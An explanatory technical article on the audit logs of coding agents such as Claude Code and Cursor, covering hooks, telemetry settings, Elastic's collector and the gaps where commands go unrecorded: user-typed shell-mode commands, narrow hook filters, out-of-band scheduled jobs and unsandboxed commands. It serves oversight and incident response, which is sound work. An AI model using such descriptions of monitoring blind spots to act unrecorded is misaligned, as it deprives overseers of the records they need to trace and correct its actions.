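# What a coding agent's audit log records and what it misses

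## How a coding agent acts and where its log is written

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to do programming work on a developer's computer. It reads and edits files, runs terminal commands and calls outside services, often taking many steps in a row without a person typing anything. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor.

Organisations that use such agents often keep an audit log, a record that lets someone establish later who did what, when and with whose approval. The log usually lists the commands that the agent started. During the same session, the developer can also type commands on the same machine, the operating system can prompt for a password, a script can start other programs, and a scheduled job can run unattended at night. Only some of this activity appears in the agent's log, depending on how the agent acts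 and which software writes the log.

### The agent loop

The language model in a coding agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. A separate agent program sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the requests in it. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are agent programs. Anthropic's introductory guide, *How Claude Code works*, describes the product as a layer around the model that provides tools and manages what the model receives. Engineers call this layer a "harness". According to Anthropic, the harness's jobs include accessing files, running shell commands and checking permissions.

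The model's requests take a fixed form, the tool call. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool, such as the shell or the file editor, and supplies the details, such as the text of a command. Any command that runs because the model made a tool call is an agent-initiated command. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes much the same one for Claude Code:

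1. The user types a request. The agent program adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message for the user or one or more tool calls.
3. For each tool call, the agent program checks whether the call may run. A rule may settle the matter, or the agent program may put the question to the user. That question is an approval prompt.
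4. The agent program runs the call and collects the output.
5. The agent program appends the output to the conversation and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The agent program runs the command and adds a second item, containing the file's text, to the conversation. Both items carry the same call identifier. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, so anyone who reads the log later depends on these identifiers to match each request to its outcome.

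A typical task is shorter. Anthropic works through the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first requests a test run, which reports three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, an edit to one of them and a second test run, which passes. The user has typed one sentence, and the agent program has run the tests twice, read two files and changed one. (The two companies count differently here. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip, so a count of turns from one product does not compare with a count from the other.)

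The permission check in step 3 does not always involve a person. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before editing files or running shell commands. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic, automatic mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283. A logged command from such a session is therefore weak evidence that anyone looked at it before it ran. When the check refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach, so a log may also contain requests that never ran.

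The agent program handles each tool call at two points in the loop, when the request arrives and when the result comes back, and this is the loop's important feature for logging. Between those points, the command runs as an ordinary process on the machine. Anthropic lets Claude Code run any command that the developer could run from the terminal.

### Transcript, hook output and telemetry events

An agent program can produce three records of a session. The transcript is the stored conversation, including the tool calls and their results. Claude Code writes it to a plain text file in the user's home directory, one structured line per item, so that the user can resume, rewind or branch the session. It holds more of the session's content than the other two records do in their usual configurations, but it has weaknesses as evidence. It sits on the developer's machine, where software running under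 the developer's account can change it. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* says that the entry format is internal and changes between versions.

Hook output comes from hooks, which are scripts or services that the agent program calls at fixed points, such as before or after each tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a tool call for `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Before running the command, Claude Code passes the tool's name and the command text to the organisation's script. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a refusal. Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model why. If the script had returned nothing, Claude Code would have gone ahead with its ordinary permission check.

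A script that receives every command before it runs can also log every command. The software company Elastic did this with Cursor, as *13 million tool calls* describes. Elastic's security team wrote a script of about 280 lines that approves every action and adds one line to a log file each time a hook fires. Another program, already on the company's computers, sends the lines to a central database. In the first two months after the rollout, the team collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. Elastic designed the script to leave out file contents, prompts and the model's replies so that it could tell its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations.

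Telemetry events are structured records that the agent program itself sends to a collector chosen by the organisation. Claude Code uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to send them. One event records whether a tool call was allowed and where that decision came from, and another records that the tool finished and whether it succeeded. Anthropic calls these events "the audit data source for Claude Code activity". An organisation has to switch the export on, and by default the events omit the text of the commands. Claude Code then sends events off the developer's machine every few seconds, so the organisation has a copy that later changes on that machine cannot alter.

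Claude Code gives a tool call the same identifier in the transcript, in the data that hooks receive and in the telemetry events, so a reader can match the records. Agreement among them does not show that they are complete, because all three come from the agent program, and an action it never handled will usually be missing from all of them.

### Audit logs and debugging logs

Software writes logs for several purposes. *Logging issues*, from the software security foundation OWASP, describes logging as a record of who did what and when, and adds that it can also include debug messages from development. A debugging log helps an engineer find out why software misbehaves. Claude Code writes one when the user starts it with `--debug`, and the log includes errors from failed attempts to send telemetry. These errors can help an administrator work out why the telemetry collector is empty, but they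 do not show who restarted a server.

The requirements for an audit record are stricter. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which requires a record to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities involved. According to CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, which reproduces a related NIST requirement, the purpose is to let an organisation trace actions to individual users and hold them accountable.

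Elastic's published sample entry for the command `npm test` includes the event type, the time, the host, the user and the agent program. The outcome field is empty because Cursor called the hook before the command ran, so a reader needs a later record to know whether the tests passed. A coding agent also complicates the last item on NIST's list. The model composed the command, but it ran under the developer's account, and an entry with only the developer's name does not show which of them composed it.

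### Who relies on these logs

Incident responders need to reconstruct events after something has gone wrong. This is difficult with coding agents because, according to Elastic, ordinary security software on the machine can't distinguish the agent's commands from those the developer typed. The responder wants to know whether a person wrote the command or a model produced it, perhaps after reading a file in which an attacker had planted instructions. Compliance staff have to show that work followed the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email disclosing information it should not have, and says the organisation must then find out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Researchers who study agent behaviour use the same logs as data. Elastic found that file reads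 outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one across its machines, which surprised its own team. Such a finding covers only the actions that the hooks report, so a researcher who wants to generalise from it has to know which actions those are.

### Coverage boundary, coverage and fidelity

A log can fall short in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone who has to draw a conclusion from a missing entry.

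The coverage boundary separates the kinds of action that a recorder can capture by design from those it cannot. Elastic's collector receives shell commands, file reads and file edits because Cursor offers hooks for them, but it does not receive the user's prompts. A search of its log for a prompt will find nothing even if the collector is working correctly, so the empty result is no evidence about what the user asked for.

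Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. If ten commands changed files during a session and the log has entries for eight of them, coverage is 80 per cent. Calculating this figure requires a second source for the total of ten, because the log has no entries for the other two commands.

Fidelity is the share of needed details that the log keeps for each recorded action. A log that covers every action can still be nearly useless if its fidelity is low. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries a database, and the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned. The action counts towards coverage, but an investigator cannot tell from the entry whether the agent read one customer's address or the whole customer table.

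The log may also lack an entry for an action that the recorder was supposed to capture. Unlike a gap at the coverage boundary, this is an in-scope loss that someone can repair. Elastic had such a loss during its rollout. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so machines that had received the new settings recorded nothing until their users restarted the program, even though the deployment tools reported success everywhere.

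### A session of five actions

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. A developer maintains a web service, and her company keeps a log of agent-initiated commands that records the time, user and outcome of each. She asks the agent to fix a failing test and deploy the new version.

1. The agent runs the test suite. The model makes a tool call for `npm test`, and the agent program runs the command.
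2. The developer types `git push` into the agent program's own input box, which sends her saved changes to the team's shared repository. This is a user-typed command, as it would also be if she had entered it in another terminal window.
3. The model makes a tool call to restart a service with `sudo`, a command that runs another command with administrator rights. The operating system asks for a password before it grants those rights, and the developer enters it. A request of this kind is a privilege prompt. It comes from the operating system, whereas an approval prompt comes from the agent program.
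4. The agent runs `make deploy`. The program `make` looks up the instructions for "deploy" in a project file and starts a script, and the script changes a setting on a remote service.
5. The same script has also scheduled a job on the developer's machine. The job runs at two in the morning, long after she has closed the session. Activity that does not itself pass through a tool call, during a session or after it, is out-of-band execution.

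The next morning the web service is down, and a colleague who was not there opens the log of agent-initiated commands to find out what happened. For each of the five actions, she needs to know whether the log has an entry and, if it does, whether she can tell from the entry what the action changed.

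## How an agent's own command becomes a log entry

Action 1 in the developer's session is the easiest to trace. The model makes a tool call for `npm test`, the agent program runs the command, and the company expects an entry in its log. If the agent program is Claude Code, the request first passes through a hook and then a permission decision. Claude Code then runs the command, creates a result event and sends it to the company's collector, which passes it on to a database. An entry can lose detail or disappear at any of these stages, often because of a default setting or a small configuration mistake.

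### Settings that determine what Claude Code sends

Claude Code sends an organisation nothing until an administrator turns on telemetry, chooses an exporter (the component that sends the data) and sets a transport protocol, which has no default. Anthropic separates metrics, which are running totals such as the number of sessions, from events, which are entries about single actions, and each has its own exporter setting. If the administrator sets up only the metrics exporter, the company will receive totals but no entry for a command such as `npm test`.

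| Setting | Default | What is missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` | Off | All metrics and events |
| `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` | Not set | All events |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Off | Command text, file paths, names of connected services, full error messages |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Off | The text of the user's prompts (their length remains) |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Off | The output of commands and the contents of files, which Claude Code attaches only to traces |

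Once event logging is on, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is the setting that matters most to an investigator. With it off, the entry for `npm test` includes the tool's name, the outcome and the duration, but not the command. An entry for a command that deleted the whole project would look much the same. Claude Code also uses the placeholder `mcp_tool` in place of the names of tools from outside services that a user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents extra tools.

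Detail logging is off by default because command arguments can contain passwords and other sensitive values. Anthropic advises organisations that turn it on to filter out such values at the receiving end. Claude Code's tracing feature, which is still in beta and links each prompt to the steps that followed from it, is a partial alternative. From version 2.1.268, a trace includes the first program of a shell command if that program is on a fixed list, even with detail logging off. The trace would show that the agent ran `npm`, but not whether it ran the tests or installed a package.

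An administrator can put all of these values in a managed settings file to apply them to every user. Anthropic recommends putting the exporter choice there too, because otherwise a developer's own setting can take precedence. Before version 2.1.217, a more specific collector address in a developer's settings overrode the managed one, so events from earlier versions may have gone to a different collector.

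### The hook that runs before the command

Claude Code first checks that the requested tool exists and that the input has the right format. If either check fails, it returns an error to the model, and according to Anthropic no hook runs. The failed request changes nothing on the machine, so an incident responder loses little without a hook record of it, but a researcher who wants to count a model's malformed requests has to use the transcript.

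The request for `npm test` passes the check, and Claude Code calls any hook the company has registered for the `PreToolUse` event. The hook receives the tool's name, the command, the model's short description of the command, the working directory, the permission mode, and identifiers for the session, the prompt and the tool call. It does not receive the time, the user's name or the machine's name, so a logging script has to add them. The hook also runs when a subagent (a helper agent that works on part of the task) calls a tool, and the input then includes the subagent's identifier.

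The `PreToolUse` hook runs before the permission decision, so its log entry shows that the model generated a call to run `npm test`. A company that logs only at this point cannot tell whether a command ran or the developer refused it.

The command can also change after a hook has logged it. Hooks can replace a tool call's input, and Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel, so one hook may log the model's original command while another rewrites it, for example to add a safer option. Anthropic warns that when a permission decision rewrites the input, the parameters in the decision event may differ from those in the result event. The result event is the better evidence of what ran.

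Claude Code deliberately calls no tool hooks for `EndConversation`, the tool the model uses to end a conversation. This omission probably matters little to an investigator, since ending a conversation doesn't have effects such as restarting a server. However, a count of tool calls from hooks can be lower than a count from the transcript even when nothing has gone wrong.

### The permission decision

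Claude Code then determines whether `npm test` may run and creates a `tool_decision` event. The event records the decision, accept or reject, and its source, such as a rule, a hook or the user.

A rejected call gets a decision event but no result event. Suppose the model later generates a call to run `rm -rf node_modules`, which would delete the project's installed packages, and the developer rejects it. A colleague who searches only the result events for `rm -rf` will find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the agent never tried to delete anything. The decision events record the attempt and, if detail logging is on, the text of the rejected command.

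Hooks are a less complete source on refusals than the `tool_decision` event. The `PermissionRequest` hook runs when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, or when it would otherwise refuse the call because the session cannot show a prompt. Its input lacks the tool call's identifier, so a reader has to match its entries to others by session, command and time. According to Anthropic, the `PermissionDenied` hook runs only when automatic mode refuses a call, and not when a user says no, another hook blocks the call or a rule forbids it. The `tool_decision` event covers all of these cases.

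### The result event

After the decision, the command runs. When it finishes, Claude Code creates a `tool_result` event. Here is a constructed pair of events for `npm test`, with detail logging on and without several of the standard fields:

```
event.name        tool_decision
event.timestamp   2026-10-05T14:02:11.310Z
event.sequence    14
tool_name         Bash
tool_use_id       toolu_01EXAMPLE
decision          accept
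source            config
tool_parameters   {"full_command": "npm test"}

event.name        tool_result
event.timestamp   2026-10-05T14:02:23.794Z
event.sequence    15
tool_name         Bash
tool_use_id       toolu_01EXAMPLE
success           false
duration_ms       12471
error_type        ShellError
decision_type     accept
decision_source   config
tool_parameters   {"full_command": "npm test"}
```

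The `tool_use_id` links the two entries. `Bash` is Claude Code's shell tool, and the source `config` means that Claude Code decided without asking the developer. In the result, `success` is false because the command ended with an error, as a test run does when a test fails. The developer asked the agent to fix a failing test, so her colleague should expect this value from the first run and not take it to mean that the agent malfunctioned.

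A reader will sometimes find an accepted decision without a result. The command may still have been running when she looked, Claude Code may have stopped before the command finished, or the result event may never have reached the collector. The decision event alone doesn't show which of these happened, and in each case the command may already have changed something.

With detail logging on, the result event has two fields for the input of a tool call. `tool_parameters` contains the full text of a shell command, which Claude Code does not shorten. `tool_input` contains the arguments of any tool, but Claude Code cuts each value at 512 characters and limits the whole field to about 4,000. If an agent runs a 2,000-character database query through the shell, the event has all of it, but if the agent sends the same query through an MCP service, the event keeps about a quarter, and the part that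 names the customers may be gone. Both actions count fully towards coverage, but the second is recorded with lower fidelity.

The event also leaves out the command's output and gives only its size in bytes. If the command fails, detail logging adds the error message. To see the output of a successful command, the reader has to look in the transcript or in a trace with content logging on, and traces cut each piece of content at 60 KB by default. When a `git commit` succeeds, though, the result event includes the commit's identifier, so the reader can go straight from the log entry to the change in the code.

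The text of other commands may show little about which files they changed. `npm test` could run a harmless check or rewrite fifty files, depending on what the project's settings define as a test. Since version 2.1.269, Claude Code can compare a Git repository before and after a shell command and pass a list of changed files to the hook that runs afterwards. Anthropic describes the list as best effort and in public beta. It contains at most 200 file paths, with the changes themselves for up to five files, and it leaves out files that Git ignores. It can also include files that another process changed at the same time. Unless someone has turned on the setting `bashEditDiffEnabled`, Claude Code does not make the comparison in every permission mode, and it never makes one for commands that run in the background. The list helps a reader decide what to examine, but an empty list does not prove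 that the command changed nothing.

A log built from hooks needs two more events to record outcomes. `PostToolUse` runs after a tool call succeeds, and `PostToolUseFailure` runs after one fails. A company that registers only `PostToolUse` would have no record of how the failed test run above ended. Neither hook runs when a user cancels a command that is still in progress. A half-finished deployment can do more damage than a complete one, so a company that relies on hooks should also log each command before it runs.

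### Sequence numbers and delivery

Each event has a sequence number, which starts at zero in each new Claude Code process. If a developer closes Claude Code after event 57 and resumes the same session after lunch, the session keeps its identifier, but the first event of the afternoon is numbered 0. Sorting by sequence number would therefore mix the afternoon's events with the morning's. Anthropic recommends sorting by timestamp and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

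When a user clears the conversation with `/clear`, Claude Code assigns a new session identifier but continues the same event numbering. A session can begin at event 31 even if no events were lost, because events 0 to 30 belong to the previous session. A gap in the middle of one process's numbers is more suspicious, and may mean that some events never arrived.

Claude Code sends events in batches, every five seconds by default. Until it sends a batch, its events exist only on the developer's machine. A crash or power cut before then could lose the last few events, which may well be the ones an investigator wants most.

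A larger loss occurs when the collector rejects the data. Versions 2.1.191 to 2.1.211 of Claude Code sent telemetry over HTTP without declaring the length of each request in advance. Microsoft's Azure Monitor and other collectors that require a declared length rejected these requests. A developer on one of these versions could work normally while the company's collector received nothing. Version 2.1.212 fixed the fault but did not recover events that collectors had already rejected. A company that finds a gap in its records can check which versions its developers were running at the time.

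An entry can also reach the database intact but not appear in search results until the user changes the query. Claude Code labels events from the terminal `claude-code` and events from the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app `claude-code-desktop`, so a search for the first label finds no desktop sessions. Elastic's query language returns at most 1,000 rows unless the user raises the limit, and Elastic advises readers to treat a result of exactly 1,000 rows as incomplete.

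### Storage and retention

The organisation decides how long to keep the events in its own database. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after 30 days by default, and the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting changes that period. The same cleanup also deletes companion files that hold the results of tool calls.

Transcripts can last longer than 30 days, which is only the age at which the cleanup task can delete them. The task runs in the background of a session, at most once per session. If it has run on the same machine in the past 24 hours, it waits at least ten minutes before starting, so it does not run in sessions that end sooner. If nobody opens Claude Code on a laptop for two months, old transcripts may still be there. Claude Code also pauses the task when it cannot read the settings well enough to determine the retention period.

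Since version 2.1.227, the task has created its own telemetry event each time it runs. According to Anthropic, the event includes the number of transcripts the task deleted, the retention period and any errors. An investigator who finds an empty transcript folder can therefore check whether routine cleanup explains it, if the company was collecting events at the time.

A late investigation may find only one of the two records. If the web service fails in October and the company investigates in December, its database may still show that `npm test` ran at 14:02 and failed. The output naming the failing test was in the transcript, which Claude Code has probably deleted by then. A company that expects slow investigations can lengthen the transcript retention period or copy transcripts elsewhere. A copy made from a hook may miss the newest messages, because Claude Code writes the transcript with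 a slight delay.

### Hooks in Claude Code and Cursor

Cursor's hooks differ from Claude Code's in ways that affect which log entries go missing. Claude Code has a few general hooks that apply to nearly every tool, and the company filters them by tool name with a pattern called a matcher. Cursor has general hooks for any tool call and separate hooks for several kinds of action.

| | Claude Code | Cursor |
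|---|---|---|
| Before a shell command | `PreToolUse` | `beforeShellExecution` |
| After a shell command | `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure` | `afterShellExecution`, plus `postToolUse` or `postToolUseFailure` |
| Before a file read | `PreToolUse` | `beforeReadFile` |
| After a file edit | `PostToolUse` | `afterFileEdit`, plus `postToolUse` |
| If the hook itself fails | The action usually goes ahead; `onFailure` can block it | The action goes ahead; `failClosed` can block it |
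| When new hook settings take effect | Normally during the session | When Cursor next starts |

A company can miss actions in Claude Code if its hook filter is too narrow. In Cursor, it can miss them if it leaves an event off its list or if Cursor has no event for that kind of action. A Claude Code hook without a filter is safer for logging because it runs for every tool call except the few that skip hooks by design, though it creates more entries.

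Both products let an action go ahead by default when a hook fails. This suits a logging hook, because if a full disk stops the script from writing, the company loses an entry but the developer can keep working. A company that would rather stop the work than lose the entry can choose to block the action, in Claude Code from version 2.1.295 on. Its developers then could not run a test whenever the logging script failed.

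### Elastic's collector

In a large deployment on Cursor, Elastic registered one script for 13 of Cursor's hook events, which cover shell commands, file reads and edits, MCP calls, subagents, and the start and end of sessions. For some of these events, Cursor waits for a response before it acts. The script therefore gives its approval before it starts writing to disk, so that a logging fault cannot hold up the agent. Elastic says the worst result of a bug is a missing log line.

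The script appends each entry to a dated file that only the user's account can read. It adds the time, the user, the machine and whether the event came from the Cursor editor, the command-line version or a remote session. The script deletes local files after 30 days because Elastic intends to keep the copy in the central database.

Elastic changed the log format early on. The first version stored the user's identity and the hook's original data, on the assumption that any further processing could happen in the database. The data was complete, but the command text was in different places for different events, which made searches slow and awkward. Elastic then had the script copy the most frequently searched fields, such as the command, file path and tool name, to the top level of each entry. The script also kept the original data, so when a Cursor update added new fields, they appeared in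 the log before anyone had adjusted the script.

Elastic installed the script on macOS and Windows through its device management software, but it had no such software for its Linux workstations. There it used Cursor's administration console, which can send a hook command to every user on the company's account but cannot send files. Elastic therefore packed a compressed copy of the script into the command. The first time a hook fires on a new machine, the command unpacks the script, checks it against a known fingerprint and installs it. If any step fails, Cursor keeps running and the log entry is missing.

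Elastic tested the collector on one laptop for about six weeks, then released it to the whole company. It gathered nearly a million events within a week and 13 million in the first two months, or nearly 12,000 per machine. The command-line version of Cursor produced almost a fifth of the 13 million, far more than Elastic had expected from the number of installations. The data also included more than 300 different MCP servers, and 86 per cent of them had only one or two users each. Before the rollout, Elastic's list of these servers included only those that people remembered to mention.

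Elastic's title gives a figure of 13 million tool calls, but the script writes one line per hook event, and a single successful shell command can trigger three events: one before it runs, one after it runs and the general one for any completed tool call. Starting or ending a session also adds a line. The number of separate actions must therefore be well below 13 million, and comparing activity between products requires removing the duplicates first. The total also includes only events that reached the collector, so without an independent count of what the agents did, it is impossible to tell what share of their actions the collector caught.

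### Hooks that did not fire

Elastic lost log entries because of a space in a file path. On macOS, Cursor keeps its system-wide hook settings in a folder under `/Library/Application Support/`, and Elastic first put its hook script there too. Cursor splits the hook command at each space, so it looked for a program at `/Library/Application`, found none and continued without an error message. Elastic moved the script to `/usr/local/share/ai-hooks/`, which has no spaces, and left only the settings file in the Cursor folder. Elastic does not give the Cursor version, so a company with a similar setup would need to test its own. The team spent the most time on this problem and on a second one, that Cursor reads hook settings only at startup. To fix the second, the device management software now detects a running copy of Cursor and asks the user to restart it.

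Claude Code has a comparable problem on Windows. Many logging hooks use the filter `Bash`, the name of the shell tool. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a program that provides a Unix-style shell, Claude Code does not offer the model the `Bash` tool and runs commands through PowerShell, so these hooks never fire. Anthropic recommends the filter `Bash|PowerShell` to cover both tools. A company that tests its logging only on Macs would not notice the fault, and after the rollout its logs would show Windows developers using the agent without ever running a command.

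Claude can also run shell commands with a tool named Monitor. Before version 2.1.314, a hook with the filter `Bash` did not run for these commands. Since that version, the hook before the command runs but the hook after it does not, so a log with this filter records when a Monitor command starts but not when it finishes. Adding Monitor to the filter, or removing the filter, fixes this.

Before version 2.1.319, if a user interrupted the agent with a new message while a tool was running, Claude Code did not start the `PostToolUse` hooks and stopped any that were already running. The log would then have no outcome for the tool call, even if the call had succeeded. Newer versions run the hooks after an interruption and give them ten seconds to finish. Anthropic suggests running slower logging scripts in the background, where this limit doesn't apply.

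If a hook script crashes, an administrator can see the failure in Claude Code's telemetry, which includes an event for each round of hooks with counts of how many succeeded, failed or stopped early. A filter that never matches leaves no such record, because no hook starts. An administrator can only infer that fault from the `hook_registered` event that Claude Code creates for every hook in its settings at the start of each session. If the log shows a `PreToolUse` hook registered on a machine every morning but no run of that hook in a month of work, the filter is probably wrong.

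### In-scope loss and the coverage boundary

Elastic meant to record shell commands on its Macs, and Cursor offers a hook for them, so the entries lost because of the space in the path were in-scope losses. So were the events that Azure Monitor rejected. A company that fixes such a fault can expect later entries to appear but usually cannot recover the earlier ones. It should also mark the affected period in its records, because someone who searches that period a year later will otherwise mistake the gap for inactivity.

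A call to `EndConversation` leaves no entry even when every hook is working, so repairing the collector would not help. The same applies to a Cursor user who signs in with a personal account on one of Elastic's Linux workstations. The administration console reaches only users on the company's account, so that user's copy of Cursor never had the hook.

Whether a gap in the log is a fault sometimes depends on what the company set out to record. Claude Code's cloud sessions run on a remote machine and do not read a developer's personal settings file, so hooks in that file do not run. If the company meant to log only work on its laptops, those sessions are out of scope, but if it told its auditors that it logs all agent activity, their absence is a fault in the setup. A written statement of the products, platforms and kinds of session the log covers lets the company establish which gaps are faults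 before an incident occurs.

A setting can also affect whether a hook fires when the model receives a file. When a developer refers to a file in her prompt with an `@` sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on file reads does not fire. The telemetry has an event for such references, but Anthropic lists only the type of reference and whether it worked, so the event does not identify the file. From version 2.1.299, an organisation can turn off the automatic insertion. Claude then receives the path with a note to read the file using its own tools, and if Claude reads it, the hook fires.

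## Commands typed by the user

In action 2, the developer types `git push` into the agent program's input box. The agent program starts the command and shows her the result, much as it did for `npm test`. But the model has made no tool call, so the hooks and telemetry events that recorded `npm test` may not fire. Her colleague could therefore find a full record of the tests but no record of the push.

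### Three places to type a command

Many agent programs treat a line that begins with an exclamation mark as a shell command. If the developer types `! git push`, the program runs the command directly instead of sending it to the model as a request. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* calls this "shell mode", and other products use "bash mode" or "bang command". Because the agent program starts the command itself, it could record the command's text, time and output.

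A developer can also type commands in a code editor's terminal pane, which offers an ordinary command line. The editor starts that shell, and the agent program is not involved in what happens there. But "she typed it in the VS Code terminal" is ambiguous, because Claude Code itself often runs in such a pane. Marmelab's *Getting More Out of Claude Code in the Terminal* (2026) comes from a developer who works that way. If Claude Code was running in the pane, the command may have gone through shell mode. If the pane showed a plain command line, Claude Code never received the command. Claude Code's telemetry has a `terminal.type` field with values such as `vscode`, `iTerm.app` and `tmux`, but the field only identifies the terminal in which Claude Code is running and does not mean that Claude Code records other commands typed there.

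The third place is a separate terminal window. The agent program isn't involved in this window or in the pane, although the shell may keep its own history. A reader is more likely to misjudge the pane when the agent program is also the editor, as Cursor is, because they may assume that one product records everything on its screen.

The shell prefix can also open a terminal outside the agent program. Claude Chic is a terminal interface for working with Claude, and its *Features* describes two modes. For a quick command such as `!git status`, Claude Chic captures the output and displays it in the chat. For a command that needs keyboard input while it runs, such as a text editor, it suspends its interface and gives the user a real terminal. Typing `/shell` with no command also opens one. If the user then runs ten commands in that terminal, the chat may show only that she opened it.

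### Why a tool hook can miss the shell prefix

Anthropic says that shell mode in Claude Code runs commands "directly without going through Claude", and that Claude does not have to interpret or approve them. It also warns that `PreToolUse` hooks run only when Claude calls a tool, so a log built on `PreToolUse` should have no entry for `! git push`, even if the hook is working. Another hook, `UserPromptSubmit`, runs when someone submits a prompt. Anthropic's description of shell mode mentions neither hooks nor telemetry, so a company that wants to catch typed commands with this hook would need to test whether it catches them.

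Claude Code has an optional sandbox that limits what a command can reach on the machine and the network. The sandbox applies to commands that Claude runs, so commands the user types in shell mode run outside it unless the session uses strict sandbox mode. For example, `npm test` can be sandboxed when Claude runs it but not when the developer types it. An investigator who knows only that the company had turned on sandboxing therefore cannot assume that every command in the session ran inside the sandbox.

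The documentation for oh-my-pi, another coding agent, shows in more detail how the two kinds of command diverge. According to *Bash tool runtime*, a tool call for the shell goes through these steps:

1. The agent program tidies the command. For example, it turns a leading `cd` into a separate setting for the working directory.
2. If the administrator has turned on the interceptor, the program compares the command with a list of rules and may block it. The default rules steer the model away from commands such as `cat` and `grep` when it has a dedicated tool for the job.
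3. The program checks that the working directory exists and sets a time limit of between one second and one hour.
4. It passes the command to a function called `executeBash()`, which runs it. If the model has asked for an interactive terminal and the session has a screen, a different function runs it instead.

When the user types a command after an exclamation mark, the session code passes it straight to `executeBash()`, skipping the tidying and the interceptor. A recorder attached to the interceptor would therefore log `cat config.yml` when the model runs it but not when the user does.

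Moving the recorder to `executeBash()` would capture the typed commands, but the recorder would then miss tool calls that run in an interactive terminal, because a different function handles those. It would also receive the model's commands in tidied form. For example, `cd api && npm test` would arrive as `npm test`, with `api` as the working directory, so a recorder that stored only the command text would lose the folder.

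Commands typed by the user and commands run by the agent can affect each other because they may run in the same shell. Both paths pass the session's identifier to `executeBash()`, which reuses an existing shell when the identifier and the shell settings match. For example, the developer might type `! export TARGET=production`, which sets a variable for later commands, and the agent might then run `make deploy`. If the shell keeps the variable, the log accurately records the agent's command but omits the one that chose where to deploy.

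Pi, a third coding agent, lets an organisation choose whether its tool hooks receive typed commands. When a user types a command, Pi creates a separate `user_bash` event that extensions can respond to. The package pi-yaml-hooks, which adds configurable hooks to Pi, has a handler for this event that does nothing by default. If the user sets `PI_YAML_HOOKS_ENABLE_USER_BASH` to 1, the handler passes each typed command to the hooks that run before the agent's own shell commands.

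For a typed command, the handler gives the hooks the tool name `bash`, as if the model had made a tool call, and a call identifier that begins with `user-bash`. A logging script that saves the identifier can separate typed commands from the agent's. If the script saves only the tool name and the command, a reader would attribute the developer's `git push` to the agent.

Even with the setting on, the log has gaps. The handler calls only the hooks that run before a command, so the entries don't include the commands' outcomes. If the handler can't find a session identifier, it lets the command run without calling the hooks and writes only a debug message. For other internal errors, it cancels the command. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version let some of these errors escape to Pi, which ignored them and ran the command anyway. A company that used that version with the setting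 on could be missing entries for commands the log was meant to cover, and those gaps would look like ordinary inactivity.

### How five products handle the shell prefix

Ona's *Bash commands* explains that Ona Agent runs a prefixed command immediately and adds the command and its output to the conversation. For OpenCode, the documentation change *docs(cli): document ! bash commands and session persistence in CLI docs* describes the output as "a tool result". This change comes from a third-party copy of the project, so it is weaker evidence than the other products' official documentation.

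| Product | Does a typed command reach a tool hook? | Does it produce a telemetry event? | Does it enter the conversation or transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, since `PreToolUse` runs only for Claude's tool calls | Unconfirmed | Yes, command and output |
| oh-my-pi | It skips the tool-call interceptor; other hooks unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably, since the code that runs it also records messages |
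| Pi with pi-yaml-hooks | Only with the setting on | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenCode | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, output as a tool result |
| Ona Agent | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, command and output |

A company can check an unconfirmed table cell for its own version in a few minutes by typing a harmless command that contains an unusual word, such as `! echo heron-4417`, and then searching each record for that word. In Claude Code's telemetry, it is safer to search by time, because the event may be recorded without the command text.

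OpenCode's wording suggests that a typed command leaves a tool result in the conversation. If it does, a researcher's script that counts tool results will count some of the developer's commands as the agent's. In Claude Code, the more likely error is to miss typed commands altogether.

### Output in the conversation without a tool event

Suppose a developer types `! npm test` in Claude Code and two tests fail. Claude Code adds the command and the failure messages to the conversation. According to Marmelab, Claude treats the output as if the developer had pasted it into the chat. She then writes "fix these", and Claude edits `auth.ts`.

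Her colleague, reading only the tool events, finds an edit to `auth.ts` with no test run before it. The model used the failure messages to find the faulty file, but those messages came through the conversation and not through a tool, so the agent seems to have picked the file without examining anything.

Anthropic's *Week 26 · June 22–26, 2026* (2026) announced that, from version 2.1.186, Claude responds to the output of a typed command without a further prompt such as "fix these". Users can restore the earlier behaviour by setting `respondToBashCommands` to `false`. According to Anthropic, the response costs the same as a normal prompt. Claude Code updates its token and cost totals after each request to the model, so the totals should rise after a typed command even if no event records the command itself, but the rise shows only that the model processed something.

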